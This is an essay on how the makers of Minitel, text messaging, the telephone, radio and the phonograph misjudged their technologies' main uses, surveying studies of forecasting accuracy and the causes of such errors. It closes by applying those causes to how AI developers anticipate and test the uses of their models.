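Minitel was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that France's state telephone administration lent free to its subscribers from the early 1980s. It displayed pages of text sent over the telephone line, using a technique called videotex. The administration was connecting new telephones so fast that its printed directories were always out of date, and it planned to replace them with an electronic one. Once millions of homes had a terminal, other organisations could use it to offer news, train times and banking. *Minitel: Welcome to the Internet* (2017), by Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, describes the result as a mix of public and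 private, in which the state ran the network and the billing while private firms ran most of the services.

Live messaging began in Strasbourg on Gretel, an early service that a local newspaper, the Dernières Nouvelles d'Alsace, had set up. Michel Landaret, who ran it, told the story to Howard Rheingold for *The Virtual Community* (1993). Users who got stuck could exchange messages with the staff, and one user broke into this help channel to talk to friends. Landaret's team noticed because it was monitoring how people used the service. It then improved the feature and offered it to everyone.

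Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, gives a slightly different account in *From Information to Communication* (1992). He writes that the operators resisted feebly at first, and may have been pretending, but quickly gave in. American telephone companies, by contrast, had spent decades telling their customers to be brief.

Part of the difference was money. In 1984 the telephone administration introduced a billing system called the Kiosque, which charged callers roughly a franc a minute on their ordinary telephone bills. The administration kept a share and passed the rest to the firm behind the service. Someone who looked up a train for two minutes spent about 2 francs, while someone who chatted for an hour spent about 60, so conversation was about the most profitable service a firm could offer. The French press had feared that Minitel would ruin newspapers and magazines, but they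 were among the firms that made money from it.

Many of the new services were erotic, and the French called them "Minitel rose". Feenberg reports that in the summer of 1985, people hopping between messaging services overloaded and crashed the national data network, which banks and government offices also relied on. Politicians and family groups complained about the erotic services, and the state later put a special tax on them while continuing to collect its share of the charges.

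By 1987, according to Feenberg, messaging took up 40% of the hours households spent on Minitel, though only a minority of users took part. The directory still received the most calls. A planner counting calls could have concluded that people were using Minitel much as intended, and missed how much time they spent on conversation.

This case is closest to an omission. The plan was for people to consult information, and strangers seem to have started talking live through a channel that Gretel's designers had built for something else. But the evidence for an omission is weaker than this story suggests. Electronic mail was well known among computer specialists by 1980, so some of the planners had probably thought about messages of some kind. The planners appear to have missed that people would pay by the minute to talk to strangers.

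### Text messages

Text messaging, or the Short Message Service (SMS), was a small part of GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that European telephone administrations drew up in the 1980s, mainly for calls. The planners noticed that the channel a phone uses to exchange control signals with the network was often idle and could carry short texts at little extra cost. A message could hold 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits, which at 7 bits per character gives the familiar limit of 160 characters.

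The planners' list of services from early 1985 already included texts sent to a phone, from a phone and to every phone in an area. They expected much of the traffic to resemble paging, such as an alert about voicemail or an instruction from an office to an engineer on the road. An engineer typed the first message on a computer and sent it to a phone on 3 December 1992 (the date given in Feinler and Vittal). Many early handsets could receive texts but not send them, which suggests that their manufacturers expected people mainly to receive them.

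The people involved remember their intentions differently. Cor Stutterheim, who headed CMG, a firm that built message centres for the operators, told the Guardian in 2002 that text messaging had not really been meant for consumers to write to each other. Friedhelm Hillebrand, a German engineer who helped draft the original proposal, told the Los Angeles Times in 2009 that he had checked whether 160 characters would be enough by typing out ordinary sentences and counting the letters, and had also considered the length of postcards. Postcards are personal messages, so he must have had something like private correspondence in mind. He also said that nobody had foreseen how quickly young people would take to texting.

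Hillebrand is a better witness than Stutterheim to the specification's purpose, since Stutterheim's firm supplied equipment for it, but Hillebrand also has more reason to want credit for the foresight. The 1985 list partly supports him, because it provided for messages from a phone as well as to one.

For several years the doubters seemed to be right. The GSM Association, which represents mobile operators, put the average in 1995 at 0.4 messages per customer per month. By the end of 2000 it was 35. Meanwhile, prepaid plans had made mobile phones available to teenagers, who couldn't sign a contract. They had to watch their credit, and a text had a fixed price and usually cost less than a call. On some networks, prepaid customers could at first text for free because the billing system couldn't charge them. Until 1999, British operators didn't let customers text people on rival networks, so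 customers couldn't text many of their friends.

Operators could see texting grow in their own message counts, and they had a financial reason to encourage it. If an operator charged 10 pence a text, a megabyte of full-length messages, or about 7,100 texts, would bring in more than £700. The operator had to pay for message centres and for extra capacity to handle the surge on New Year's Eve, but it had already built most of the network for calls.

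SMS, like ARPANET mail, was misranked. Its planners listed messages between users as a use and designed the length of a text around ordinary sentences, but they expected SMS to be a modest addition to the telephone service. Whether texting later became the dominant use of the mobile phone depends on the measure. In the United States, the research firm Nielsen counted an average of 357 texts and 204 calls per subscriber per month in mid-2008, but calls still brought in more of the operators' revenue.

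## How typical are these cases?

The phonograph, the telephone, ARPANET, Minitel and text messaging all surprised their makers to some degree. But these cases alone can't show how often makers get the main use wrong, because people remember them partly for not going to plan. Five surprises in a random sample of five communication technologies would be good evidence that makers usually misjudge the main use. Even if makers were wrong half the time, all five would be surprises in only one such sample in 32.

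*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* claims that "in many, even most, cases" people use a technology in ways that differ widely from what its inventors had in mind. The essay's examples are mobile phones, computers, cars and railways, which all spread surprisingly widely, but none of them shows people using the technology for something its makers hadn't planned. The claim may still be right, but it needs better evidence.

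### Plans that worked make dull stories

A technology that people use as intended gives a writer nothing to tell. Nobody dines out on the story of an inventor who built a burglar alarm and sold it to people who were afraid of burglars. The resulting selection bias can be large. If a share *s* of all technologies surprise their makers, and writers retell a share *a* of the surprises but only a share *b* of the cases that went to plan, then

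share of surprises among the stories = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose writers tell the stories of half the technologies that surprised their makers and 2% of those that were used as planned. If 100 out of 500 technologies were surprises, readers would hear about 50 surprises and 8 technologies that were used as planned. Surprises would make up 86% of the stories even though the true rate was 20%. If 400 of the 500 were surprises, they would make up 99% of the stories. A reader who has heard almost nothing but surprises therefore has little basis for judging whether the true rate is closer to 20% or 80%.

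Some writers collect only the failures. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) takes several from *The Experts Speak*, a book of mistaken predictions, including Edison's supposed view that his phonograph was "not of any commercial value". He may have said this, but in 1878 he published a long list of commercial uses for it. The same passage mocks the radio inventor Lee de Forest for dismissing television as a commercial impossibility in 1926. It omits that he had been running daily radio broadcasts in New York ten years earlier, for an audience of mostly amateurs, according to earlyradiohistory.us.

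Quartz concludes from a list of famous wrong predictions that experts are "systematically wrong" about a technology's main uses, among other things. But a list chosen for its failures can't show how often experts are wrong. Statisticians call a version of this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after something extreme has happened, whoever always predicts the extreme will look best.

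Selection also hides some errors, because popular histories tend to leave out products that nobody wanted. The makers of those products misjudged the public at least as badly as Edison did, but making something nobody wants is a different mistake from mispredicting a product's main use.

### The Western Union memo

The best-known story of a misjudged communication technology is mostly wrong. Bell's side supposedly offered the telephone patents to Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, for $100,000 in 1876. A committee then supposedly advised against the purchase in a memo, calling the plan for telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it" and asking why anyone would use one when he could send a messenger to the telegraph office.

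Wondermark's *True Stuff*, building on research by Phil Lapsley, concludes that somebody made up the committee's memo. It appears in no newspaper of the period. Its first known printing is in a 1968 engineering journal, and the man who put it there said he had combined two versions that circulated among engineers in the 1950s and 1960s. Chauncey Depew, often described as the Western Union president to whom the memo was addressed, was a railway lawyer who joined the company's board in 1881 and never ran it.

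Two later recollections support part of the story. Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant, recalled in 1915 that Western Union had turned down an offer of $100,000 "somewhat contemptuously", though he is the only source for the figure. Depew wrote in 1924 that Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, had offered him a sixth of the business for $10,000. Depew asked William Orton, Western Union's actual president, who told him the telephone was a toy.

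This advice is poor evidence of what Orton believed about the telephone's use, because he was talking his friend Depew out of financing a competitor. Orton disliked Hubbard, who had campaigned against Western Union in Congress. He also told Depew that Western Union owned a rival patent and would take the business away from Bell if it proved to be worth anything, and he went to Depew's house that evening to say so again. The following year, Western Union began producing its own telephones, designed by Edison.

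Wondermark suggests that Orton probably failed to imagine how the telephone would change everyday life, which is a reasonable guess. Orton had built up Western Union on short commercial messages such as stock trades, and a telegraph line could by then carry four at once. But no surviving document shows him forecasting what people would use telephones for.

The memo still circulates without a source, as does the disputed 75% figure for ARPANET mail. Elon University's *1870s*, a timeline of telephone history, reprints the memo with a note that some people think it apocryphal. Just above it, the timeline includes a skeptical remark that "President" Rutherford Hayes supposedly made to Bell in 1876, the year before Hayes took office.

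### Makers who were roughly right

Bell himself forecast the telephone's general use well. In an 1878 letter to English investors, quoted in *The History of the Telephone*, he wrote that it was possible to "connect every man's house, office or factory with a central station", so that each could talk directly to his neighbours. He described underground or overhead cables with branch wires to homes and shops. The first exchange opened at about this time, so Bell was expanding on something that had already begun. A year later Theodore Vail, the Bell company's general manager, wanted the agents to hear of a plan to link cities "for the purpose of personal communication". According to *The Expansion of the Business*, another chapter of the same history, most telephone men thought this was just talk.

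Early ideas for the telephone included broadcasting as well as conversation. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet down the wire. American Heritage describes a telephone newspaper in Hungary that offered news, concerts and lectures from 1893 and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. But Bell and the general manager foresaw conversation. Quartz's claim that early forecasters saw the telephone primarily as a broadcasting device and missed conversation completely is therefore true of only some of them.

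A historian who sorts uses broadly ("two-way speech") would say the telephone's makers foresaw how it would be used, but one who sorts them by purpose ("business", "gossip") would say they didn't. Any estimate of how often makers misjudge uses therefore depends on how one sorts the uses.

The most famous story of foresight is about radio, and it needs as much checking as the Western Union memo. David Sarnoff was a mid-level manager at American Marconi, a wireless company that later became the core of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In his "radio music box" memo, he proposed a box with a loudspeaker for the living room that would receive music from a transmitter 25 to 50 miles away, as well as lectures, national events and baseball scores. He wrote that selling the box to a million families at $75 each would bring in $75 million.

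Sarnoff dated the memo to 1915 or 1916. According to earlyradiohistory.us, the historian who first published it in full in 1938 got the text from RCA and never saw the original. Louise Benjamin later searched Sarnoff's papers and found a short note from November 1916 that mentions a "music box scheme", but no document from those years that contains the memo's famous detail. Wording nearly identical to the memo's appears in a report that Sarnoff submitted in January 1920. So he had some version of the idea by 1916, but the firm evidence for the full plan dates only from 1920. By 1916 he could also have heard De Forest's broadcasts from the city where he lived and worked.

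Even with the later date, Sarnoff described home broadcasting before the boom in receiver sales that began in 1922. He wrongly expected receiver sales to finance the programmes; an RCA committee later concluded that they could not be financed without advertising. Florencia Pierri, writing for the Sarnoff collection at The College of New Jersey, calls his estimates of homes and profits "wildly low" and reports that RCA sold $83.5 million of radios within three years. That total is close to his $75 million, though RCA was only one of the firms selling radios, and Sarnoff had offered his million families as an illustration rather than a prediction.

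The web browser is a third case, in which two makers disagreed. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe how Tim Berners-Lee designed the World Wide Web for the exchange of serious ideas and worried about people using it for recreation. Marc Andreessen, a student who worked on the early graphical browser Mosaic, saw the Web as a mass medium for entertainment and education. The commercial browser his team released in October 1994 had 1.1 million users within ten months. By 2002 most Americans with an Internet connection were spending over an hour a day online on a mix of leisure, learning, work and shopping, which fits Andreessen's view better.

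Stories of foresight are also selected in hindsight. A firm employs many people with many ideas, so someone can usually find one who turned out to be right. A short note from one manager doesn't show that American Marconi foresaw broadcasting, and Vail's colleagues didn't believe him.

### Pool's telephone forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed a research programme on communications policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to go beyond anecdotes. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he gathered 186 predictions made over 65 years, starting in 1876. He sorted them by whether they predicted how people would use the telephone, how that use would change society, how the telephone's spread alone would change society, or something else. Then he assessed with hindsight which had been good, which had gone wrong and why.

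Bell's letter is among the good forecasts. The bad ones include forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime, which came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone developers or experts on policing. According to Book and Frontani, Pool's explanation is that the best forecasters considered the market and the technology together. Few of the predictions contained any market analysis. Bell's letter fits this explanation because anyone asking investors for money had to explain where the wires would go and who would want them.

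Knowing both the technology and the market did not guarantee an accurate forecast, however. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He knew the technology, and his point about cheap labour made sense for the British market.

Forecasters who thought about wires and customers together may also have done better because they were often building the system and could make their forecasts come true. Vail predicted that the company would connect cities and then helped to run the company that connected them, whereas a journalist who predicted the end of crime had no power to bring it about. Pool's comparison can't easily separate good judgement from control over the outcome. Pool himself acknowledged the difficulty of hindsight, remarking that "post-diction is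 almost as hard as prediction" (quoted in American Heritage).

Book and Frontani applied his categories to 244 predictions about the Internet that appeared in the press or a popular book between 1993 and 1995. They decided not to grade the predictions because most were worded too loosely to measure.

### What happens when someone keeps score

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about many technologies in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, even though the earliest had had more than 80 years to do so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same did about as well as those who predicted change.

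Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. John Carty, an AT&T chief engineer, made both kinds of prediction. According to Elon University, in 1891 he called telephony without wires an interesting possibility, and elsewhere he predicted that a world telephone system would join humanity in one brotherhood.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of judging effects. Graham Rayman reviews a long list of social changes that people had expected from the telephone, and reports Fischer's conclusion that nobody could prove any of them had occurred. A use is also not quite the same as an effect. A cylinder's ability to hold a hymn is a fact about the technology, drinkers paying to hear it is a use, and any change this makes to the saloon is an effect. Forecasts of use probably fall between Wise's two categories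 in difficulty, because they depend on what people want but are easier to check than forecasts of effects such as brotherhood.

Wise tested technical expertise, which is only half of what Pool thought a forecaster needed. His finding about expertise may therefore be consistent with Pool's, even though Pool's best forecasters included the telephone's inventor.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored a single well-known list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, considered very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts independently rated every forecast from 1 (remarkable and fulfilled) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 for things that might still happen. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This test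 was stricter than Wise's because a forecast that five judges rated 2 and three rated 3 would fail, with an average of 2.4.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were rated among the most accurate, and the forecast of human hibernation was rated among the least. Albright attributes the difference between fields to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already showed in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

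The forecasts rarely covered what people would do with computers, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that such uses can be predicted. One of the best-rated items, "pervasive business use of computers", was right that computers would spread. It didn't specify what businesses would do with them, so nobody could have designed an email program or a spreadsheet from it.

Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell whether 45% was impressive. Kahn and Wiener expected a much higher rate, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Hit rates also depend heavily on whose forecasts a scorer picks. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of H. G. Wells's predictions in a 1901 book were at least partly right, while Cold Takes puts the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein closer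 to 35%.

The largest of these exercises is a 2012 study by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, which checked 2,092 technology forecasts. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the study found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than longer ones. Fye (2013) likewise found that, of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon significantly influenced accuracy. The most reliable method can't be used to forecast a new use before release, because there are no past figures to work from.

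### How much weight the history can bear

To establish a real base rate, researchers would have to start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every service that a national telephone authority launched over 20 years, including the failures. They would then compare what the planners wrote before each launch with the measured share of each use. Pool, Wise and Albright all started from published predictions, many by people who did not make the technologies, and Wise and Albright counted whether the predicted developments happened, not which use came to dominate.

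The five histories are also not independent pieces of evidence. In four of them (the telephone, ARPANET, Minitel and mobile phones), ordinary people wanted to exchange messages or chat more than the planners had allowed for. These four cases are close to repeats of the same surprise, and they provide little evidence about technologies that have nothing to do with conversation.

The history shows that competent makers have repeatedly misjudged the main use of their technology, sometimes for decades, but not that makers usually do. The scored forecasts suggest that errors about technology in general are common. On this evidence, anyone who put the chance of misjudging a new technology's main use below 10% or above 90% would need a special reason. That range is too wide to calculate with, but a maker doesn't need a precise figure to decide whether to look for unplanned uses, because even a one-in-five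 chance of misjudgment makes it risky to rely on a plan that works only if the usage forecast is right.

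## Why do makers misjudge use?

A developer who wants to forecast use better than Edison or the telephone companies did needs to know why they went wrong and whether the same causes apply to AI. Historians, economists and sociologists have proposed at least six causes. With hindsight, a writer can make almost any cause fit almost any case, so the most informative cases are those in which a supposed cause was absent and the makers still misjudged use, or was present and they judged it correctly.

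The economist Nathan Rosenberg gives the broadest account in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He thinks that once an invention first succeeds commercially, new questions arise, above all about what it is for. Joseph Schumpeter, an earlier economist, had encouraged the view that this first success settles the big questions. Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" describes the makers' position better than "uncertainty", because they lack even a rough probability for each possible use.

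### Reasoning from the older technology

Rosenberg finds that people repeatedly mistook a new technology for a supplement to an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was unsuitable for a waterway. In 1915 John Carty, the telephone engineer, expected the wireless telephone mainly to reach places where nobody could string a wire. Bell's patent described the telephone as an improvement in telegraphy.

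The telephone fits this explanation best, since its promoters expected calls to be like telegrams, short and mostly about business. Text messaging fits too, since its planners had paging in mind. But the engineer Hillebrand also reasoned from an older technology, the postcard, and he came close to predicting how people would text. So it matters more which older technology people reason from than whether they reason from one at all. Even a good predecessor doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Roberts knew that people exchanged mail on shared computers, but in 1967 he still ranked mail low as a reason to build a network.

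A related mistake is to expect the new technology to replace the old one. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of the railway, which both supporters and opponents expected to do away with the horse. But horses still carried goods to the station, and their number in Britain didn't peak until 1905.

Some inventions have no obvious predecessor. Rosenberg's example is the laser, which Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent because light waves had never mattered to communications. Similarly, no machine before the phonograph had played back a voice. In such cases, the problem the inventor first set out to solve can limit the forecast instead. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Computers designed for differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing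 too, which Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, had said in 1956 would be an amazing coincidence.

### The customer who pays

Edison had commercial reasons to prefer dictation. In the case-study collection *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), W. Bernard Carlson traces them to Edison's early work on the telegraph. Managers at firms such as Western Union knew what they wanted and could pay for it. Edison had also failed to sell an electric vote recorder to legislatures, because legislators saw it as a threat to filibustering. Selling to the general public meant dealing with thousands of small communities, each with its own tastes, and he preferred to leave that to local businessmen.

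When Edison began making phonographs in quantity in the late 1880s, he built them for offices. Carlson notes that Edison worked on making speech clearer rather than louder, so that typists wouldn't miss words. A family listening together would probably have preferred more volume.

Madeleine Akrich, a sociologist writing in the same collection, calls such built-in assumptions a "script". Designers imagine a user with certain skills, tastes and motives, and build the object for that person. Her main example is a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency sponsored for poor countries. The clients, who were the agency and the governments that would receive the kits as gifts, wanted something foolproof. The designers therefore chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries to prevent tampering. They also fixed the length of the wires to protect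 the kit's performance and left out a separate switch.

Akrich saw the effects of these choices only when she watched people use the kits in Africa. The wires didn't suit rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital didn't stock the batteries or the tubes. The only switch was on the lamp, which was often out of reach, and the contractor forbade users to call a local electrician. Each decision had made sense for the clients, who would not use the lamp themselves.

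She contrasts the kit with the small petrol generators that the authorities in Senegal gave to village youth groups. The groups rented them out for parties and other events, which was easy because the renter paid for the fuel. A solar panel uses no fuel, so there is no similar measure of how much somebody has used it. A design can make an unplanned use easy, or prevent it so completely that the maker never hears of it, as happened with the early mobile phones that could receive texts but not send them.

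Which uses a maker welcomes depends partly on how customers pay, as well as who they are. American telephone companies earned nothing extra from a long local call, while the French administration charged for Minitel by the minute. This contrast is probably the best evidence in the histories that tariffs matter, although the two cases are decades apart and differ in much else. Tariffs can't explain why Roberts ranked mail low, though, because ARPANET's users paid nothing for years.

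### Ranking uses by worth

Makers also tend to confuse how important a use is with how common it will be. Alfred Tate, Edison's secretary, recalled in 1938 that Edison agreed to "amusement" phonographs only reluctantly, after the office trade failed. According to Tate, whom Carlson quotes, Edison associated them with musical boxes, which people saw as toys, and didn't want to be famous for such things. Tate was writing about half a century later, and his account is hard to reconcile with Edison's enthusiasm for music in 1878. Perhaps Edison liked the idea of recorded music but didn't want to be known for it.

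Disapproval is hard to separate from financial interest, because both usually led makers to discourage the same uses. The telephone companies disapproved of gossip on local lines but advertised long-distance calls with sentimental slogans, which suggests that their objection was partly about money. The phonograph trade provides a better test, because the writer who warned against coin machines in 1891 knew how much they earned. The test isn't perfect, since doubts about how long the revenue would last contributed to the objection, but contempt for amusement seems to have had some effect of its own.

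### Is conversation always undervalued?

Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T Labs, argued in *Content is Not King* (2001) that decision-makers regularly overvalue content, by which he means material that professionals prepare for large audiences, and undervalue communication between individuals. If he is right, makers could have predicted some of the surprises. Those whose technology could carry messages between people should have expected more messaging than they planned for.

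Much of Odlyzko's evidence is about what people would pay for. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of the American mail but brought in no more than 15% of its revenue, so letters paid for nearly everything. The Hungarian telephone newspaper cost 18 forints a year, when an ordinary telephone subscription cost 150. In 1997 the American telephone industry took in $256 billion and the film industry $63 billion. Odlyzko also points to the mobile operators of his own time, who were surprised that customers loved text messages and had little interest in WAP, a system for delivering content to phones. He also cites an early twentieth-century study for the city of Chicago that recommended charging for telephone service by the call to reduce "useless calls".

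The main objection is that some technologies expected to carry private messages became mass media instead. Rosenberg describes how the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, but it became a broadcasting medium. Edison expected people to use the phonograph to send each other recorded letters, but they bought music by professionals instead. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) quotes Fischer's view that Americans turned the telephone and the car into "technologies of sociability", but he names books and television as technologies that did not develop this way.

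Odlyzko's figures are also less one-sided than his title. In 1997, American households spent more on content ($133.5 billion) than on telephone service ($85.4 billion). He argues that much of the content money goes to the content's makers, and that only the rest could help pay for a network. This is a fair point about financing networks, but it doesn't show what people value or how they spend their time. He is wrong to list Minitel among the systems that failed because they had poor facilities for conversation, or none, since messaging was one of its largest uses by time.

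His own forecasts had mixed results. He correctly expected people to fill their disks with photographs and home videos and send them to relatives. He also expected most content to arrive as ordinary file downloads and real-time video to remain a small part of Internet traffic, but streaming has since become a very large part of that traffic. In *Content is not king* (2005), a later talk, he describes content as big and important, but less so than connectivity. His argument is most useful as a reason to check whether a plan has given conversation too little weight, since a maker who applied it as a law would have got radio and the phonograph wrong.

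### Early users and later ones

The first people to use a technology may want different things from it than later users do. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argue more generally that different social groups can see different things in the same object. They call this "interpretative flexibility". The disagreement ends in "closure", when the groups settle on one version of the object.

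Their main example from technology is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups that mattered to the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, including producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The air-filled tyre shows how a product can succeed for a reason its maker didn't have in mind. According to *The Social Construction*, a summary of the theory, Dunlop saw the tyre as the best cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration, and few people liked the tyre at first, but sporting cyclists wanted it once it proved to be faster.

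If Pinch and Bijker are right, a forecast can describe one group accurately and still be badly wrong about the whole market. But their theory doesn't tell a maker in advance which group will prevail. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, tries to improve the theory with ideas from organizational sociology and political economy about structural influences. The telephone suggests why these are needed, since companies and subscribers had different ideas of what a call was for, but only the companies could print instructions in the directory.

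von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, is more hopeful about learning from early users. He finds that between 10% and nearly 40% of users in the studies he reviews develop or modify products themselves. They do so partly because information about needs is "sticky", meaning that it is costly to move from the people who have it to anyone else. A manufacturer knows how to build things, and the user knows what the job requires.

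He thinks the most useful people to watch are "lead users", who are ahead of most others on some important trend and expect to gain a lot from a solution. In the 1970s a group of windsurfers in Hawaii started jumping waves, but they kept coming off their boards in mid-air. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered an experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two his friends had fitted straps to their own boards. By 1998 more than a million people were windsurfing, and a large fraction of the boards on sale included ideas that lead users had developed.

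The Minitel user who broke into the help channel was a lead user in this sense, and so were the ARPA managers who read their mail during meetings. But early customers aren't always lead users. The business customers who bought the first mobile phones gave little hint of how teenagers would text, because they weren't ahead of anyone on that trend. Trends are also easier to recognize afterwards. In von Hippel's data on 30 innovations, the strength of the inventor's lead-user characteristics accounted for about 28% of the variation in how attractive the innovations were to the wider market. Lead users are therefore worth finding, but a maker who followed only them would often be misled.

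### Falling prices and missing parts

Makers sometimes judge the technology in front of them correctly but fail to foresee how much it will change. Rosenberg defends Thomas Watson of IBM, whom many writers mock for seeing little demand for computers in the 1940s. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Watson may have been right about the market for machines like that, but he failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become.

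Even specialists can be wrong about improvements that are only months away. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Other uses become possible only after a second invention. Telephone companies had no use for the laser until they had glass fibres that could carry its light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs could not have seen the laser's importance without also foreseeing the fibres.

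Several of the historical surprises depended on improvements of this kind. Coin-operated phonographs needed cylinders that lasted for thousands of plays. Paid conversation on Minitel became a big business after the new billing system arrived, and texting spread with prepaid plans. But ARPANET mail only required combining two existing programs, and telephone gossip needed no new invention. Technical change can explain why a use arrived late, but not why companies discouraged a use that was already common.

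Foreseeing the use may not be enough, either. Rosenberg reports that some American and Japanese developers of the video recorder saw that families might want one. The Japanese firms were more confident that they could make it cheap enough and good enough, and they kept working on it after the American pioneers gave up.

### Uses that need other users

Some uses are worth little until many other people have the technology. Suppose a household has 20 friends, spread evenly through a town of 1,000 households. If 5% of households own a telephone, the household can expect to reach one friend by phone, and at 50% it can expect to reach ten. Suppose also that each household with a telephone calls every friend it can reach twice a month and makes ten practical calls a month to shops, doctors and offices, all of which had telephones from the start.

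| | 5% of households | 50% of households |
|---|---|---|
| Friends within reach | 1 | 10 |
| Social calls per household per month | 2 | 20 |
| Practical calls per household per month | 10 | 10 |
| Social share of calls | 17% | 67% |
| Social calls in the whole town per month | 100 | 10,000 |

The main use of the telephone has changed without any change in people's tastes. More than a third of the early households would probably have no friend with a telephone to call. A manager who studied the early figures would conclude, from accurate measurements, that people wanted the telephone for errands.

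In this example, ten times as many telephones produce a hundred times as many social calls. Metcalfe's law is based on this idea. It is a rule of thumb that the value of a communication network is proportional to the square of its number of members. Odlyzko accepts the law's general direction but thinks it leaves out important factors. One reason for caution is that a household probably won't call its tenth friend as often as its first.

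Friends also tend to buy things at about the same time. If wealthy families buy telephones first and mostly know each other, an early household might have five friends with telephones instead of one. Half of its calls would then be social even at 5% adoption, and the early data would be much less misleading. This may be why email did so well on a network as small as ARPANET, whose users were researchers with colleagues at the other sites. The farmers who held concerts over the telephone line in 1907 also knew each other, as neighbours.

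Texting in Britain fits the explanation better. A text could reach only another mobile phone, and until 1999 only one on the same network, whereas a mobile call could reach almost any telephone in the country. Odlyzko reports that the number of texts grew about ninefold, from 159 million in the second quarter of 1999 to 1.42 billion in the second quarter of 2000. Minutes of mobile calls grew by only about two-thirds over the same period. Prepaid phones were also spreading among the young at the time, so the wider reach of texts doesn't explain all of their growth.

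This cause does not apply to the phonograph, since a family could enjoy a record whether or not anyone else owned a machine. It also does little to explain how telephone companies behaved in 1909, because the manager in Seattle had already measured social calls and wanted fewer of them.

### When a maker can still change course

A misjudgement does less damage if the maker can easily correct it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that this is difficult because "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. He used the car as an example. Its design would have been easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains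 that by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed and obstruct control.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's remedies receive less attention than his dilemma. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, keep looking for mistakes, and prefer technologies with a low "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. He also preferred technologies that let people find and fix a mistake quickly, and that perform almost as well despite it. Genus and Stirling object that he didn't say how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

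The historical cases fit the dilemma only partly. The erotic services on Minitel do fit, because by the time politicians complained about them, the state and many private firms were earning money from them. The telephone companies, however, knew about social calls early and could have stopped discouraging them by printing a different notice in the directory. They lacked the will to change, and more early information would not have given it to them.

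### Which causes apply to AI models

Five of the six causes apply to AI developers, some more strongly than others.

Changing prices and complementary inventions probably matter more for AI than they did for the phonograph. Developers replace their models often, and deployers connect them to new tools and data, so a usage forecast can become outdated within months even if what users want hasn't changed.

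Makers are as tempted to reason from an older technology today as they were in 1876. A chatbot resembles a search engine, an encyclopedia, a secretary, a tutor and a friend. A developer who thinks of it as a better search engine will tend to test whether it finds facts, and may not test how it behaves late in a long personal conversation. Going through the whole list of predecessors takes little effort and should at least help the developer omit fewer uses.

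The paying customer's interests matter for AI too. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee has the same reason to dislike long conversations as a telephone company with flat-rate subscribers, while one that charges by the amount of text has a reason to welcome them. When a deployer pays, the developer may be as far from the user as the designers of the lighting kit were. But a text box is harder to restrict than a lamp, because people can type requests the deployer never meant to allow. Even if the model refuses such a request, it can leave a record.

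Anyone who chooses tests risks ranking uses by their worth. Evaluators have good reasons to put dangerous uses ahead of common ones, but it is a mistake to assume that a use is rare because it seems trivial, as gossip and saloon music once seemed.

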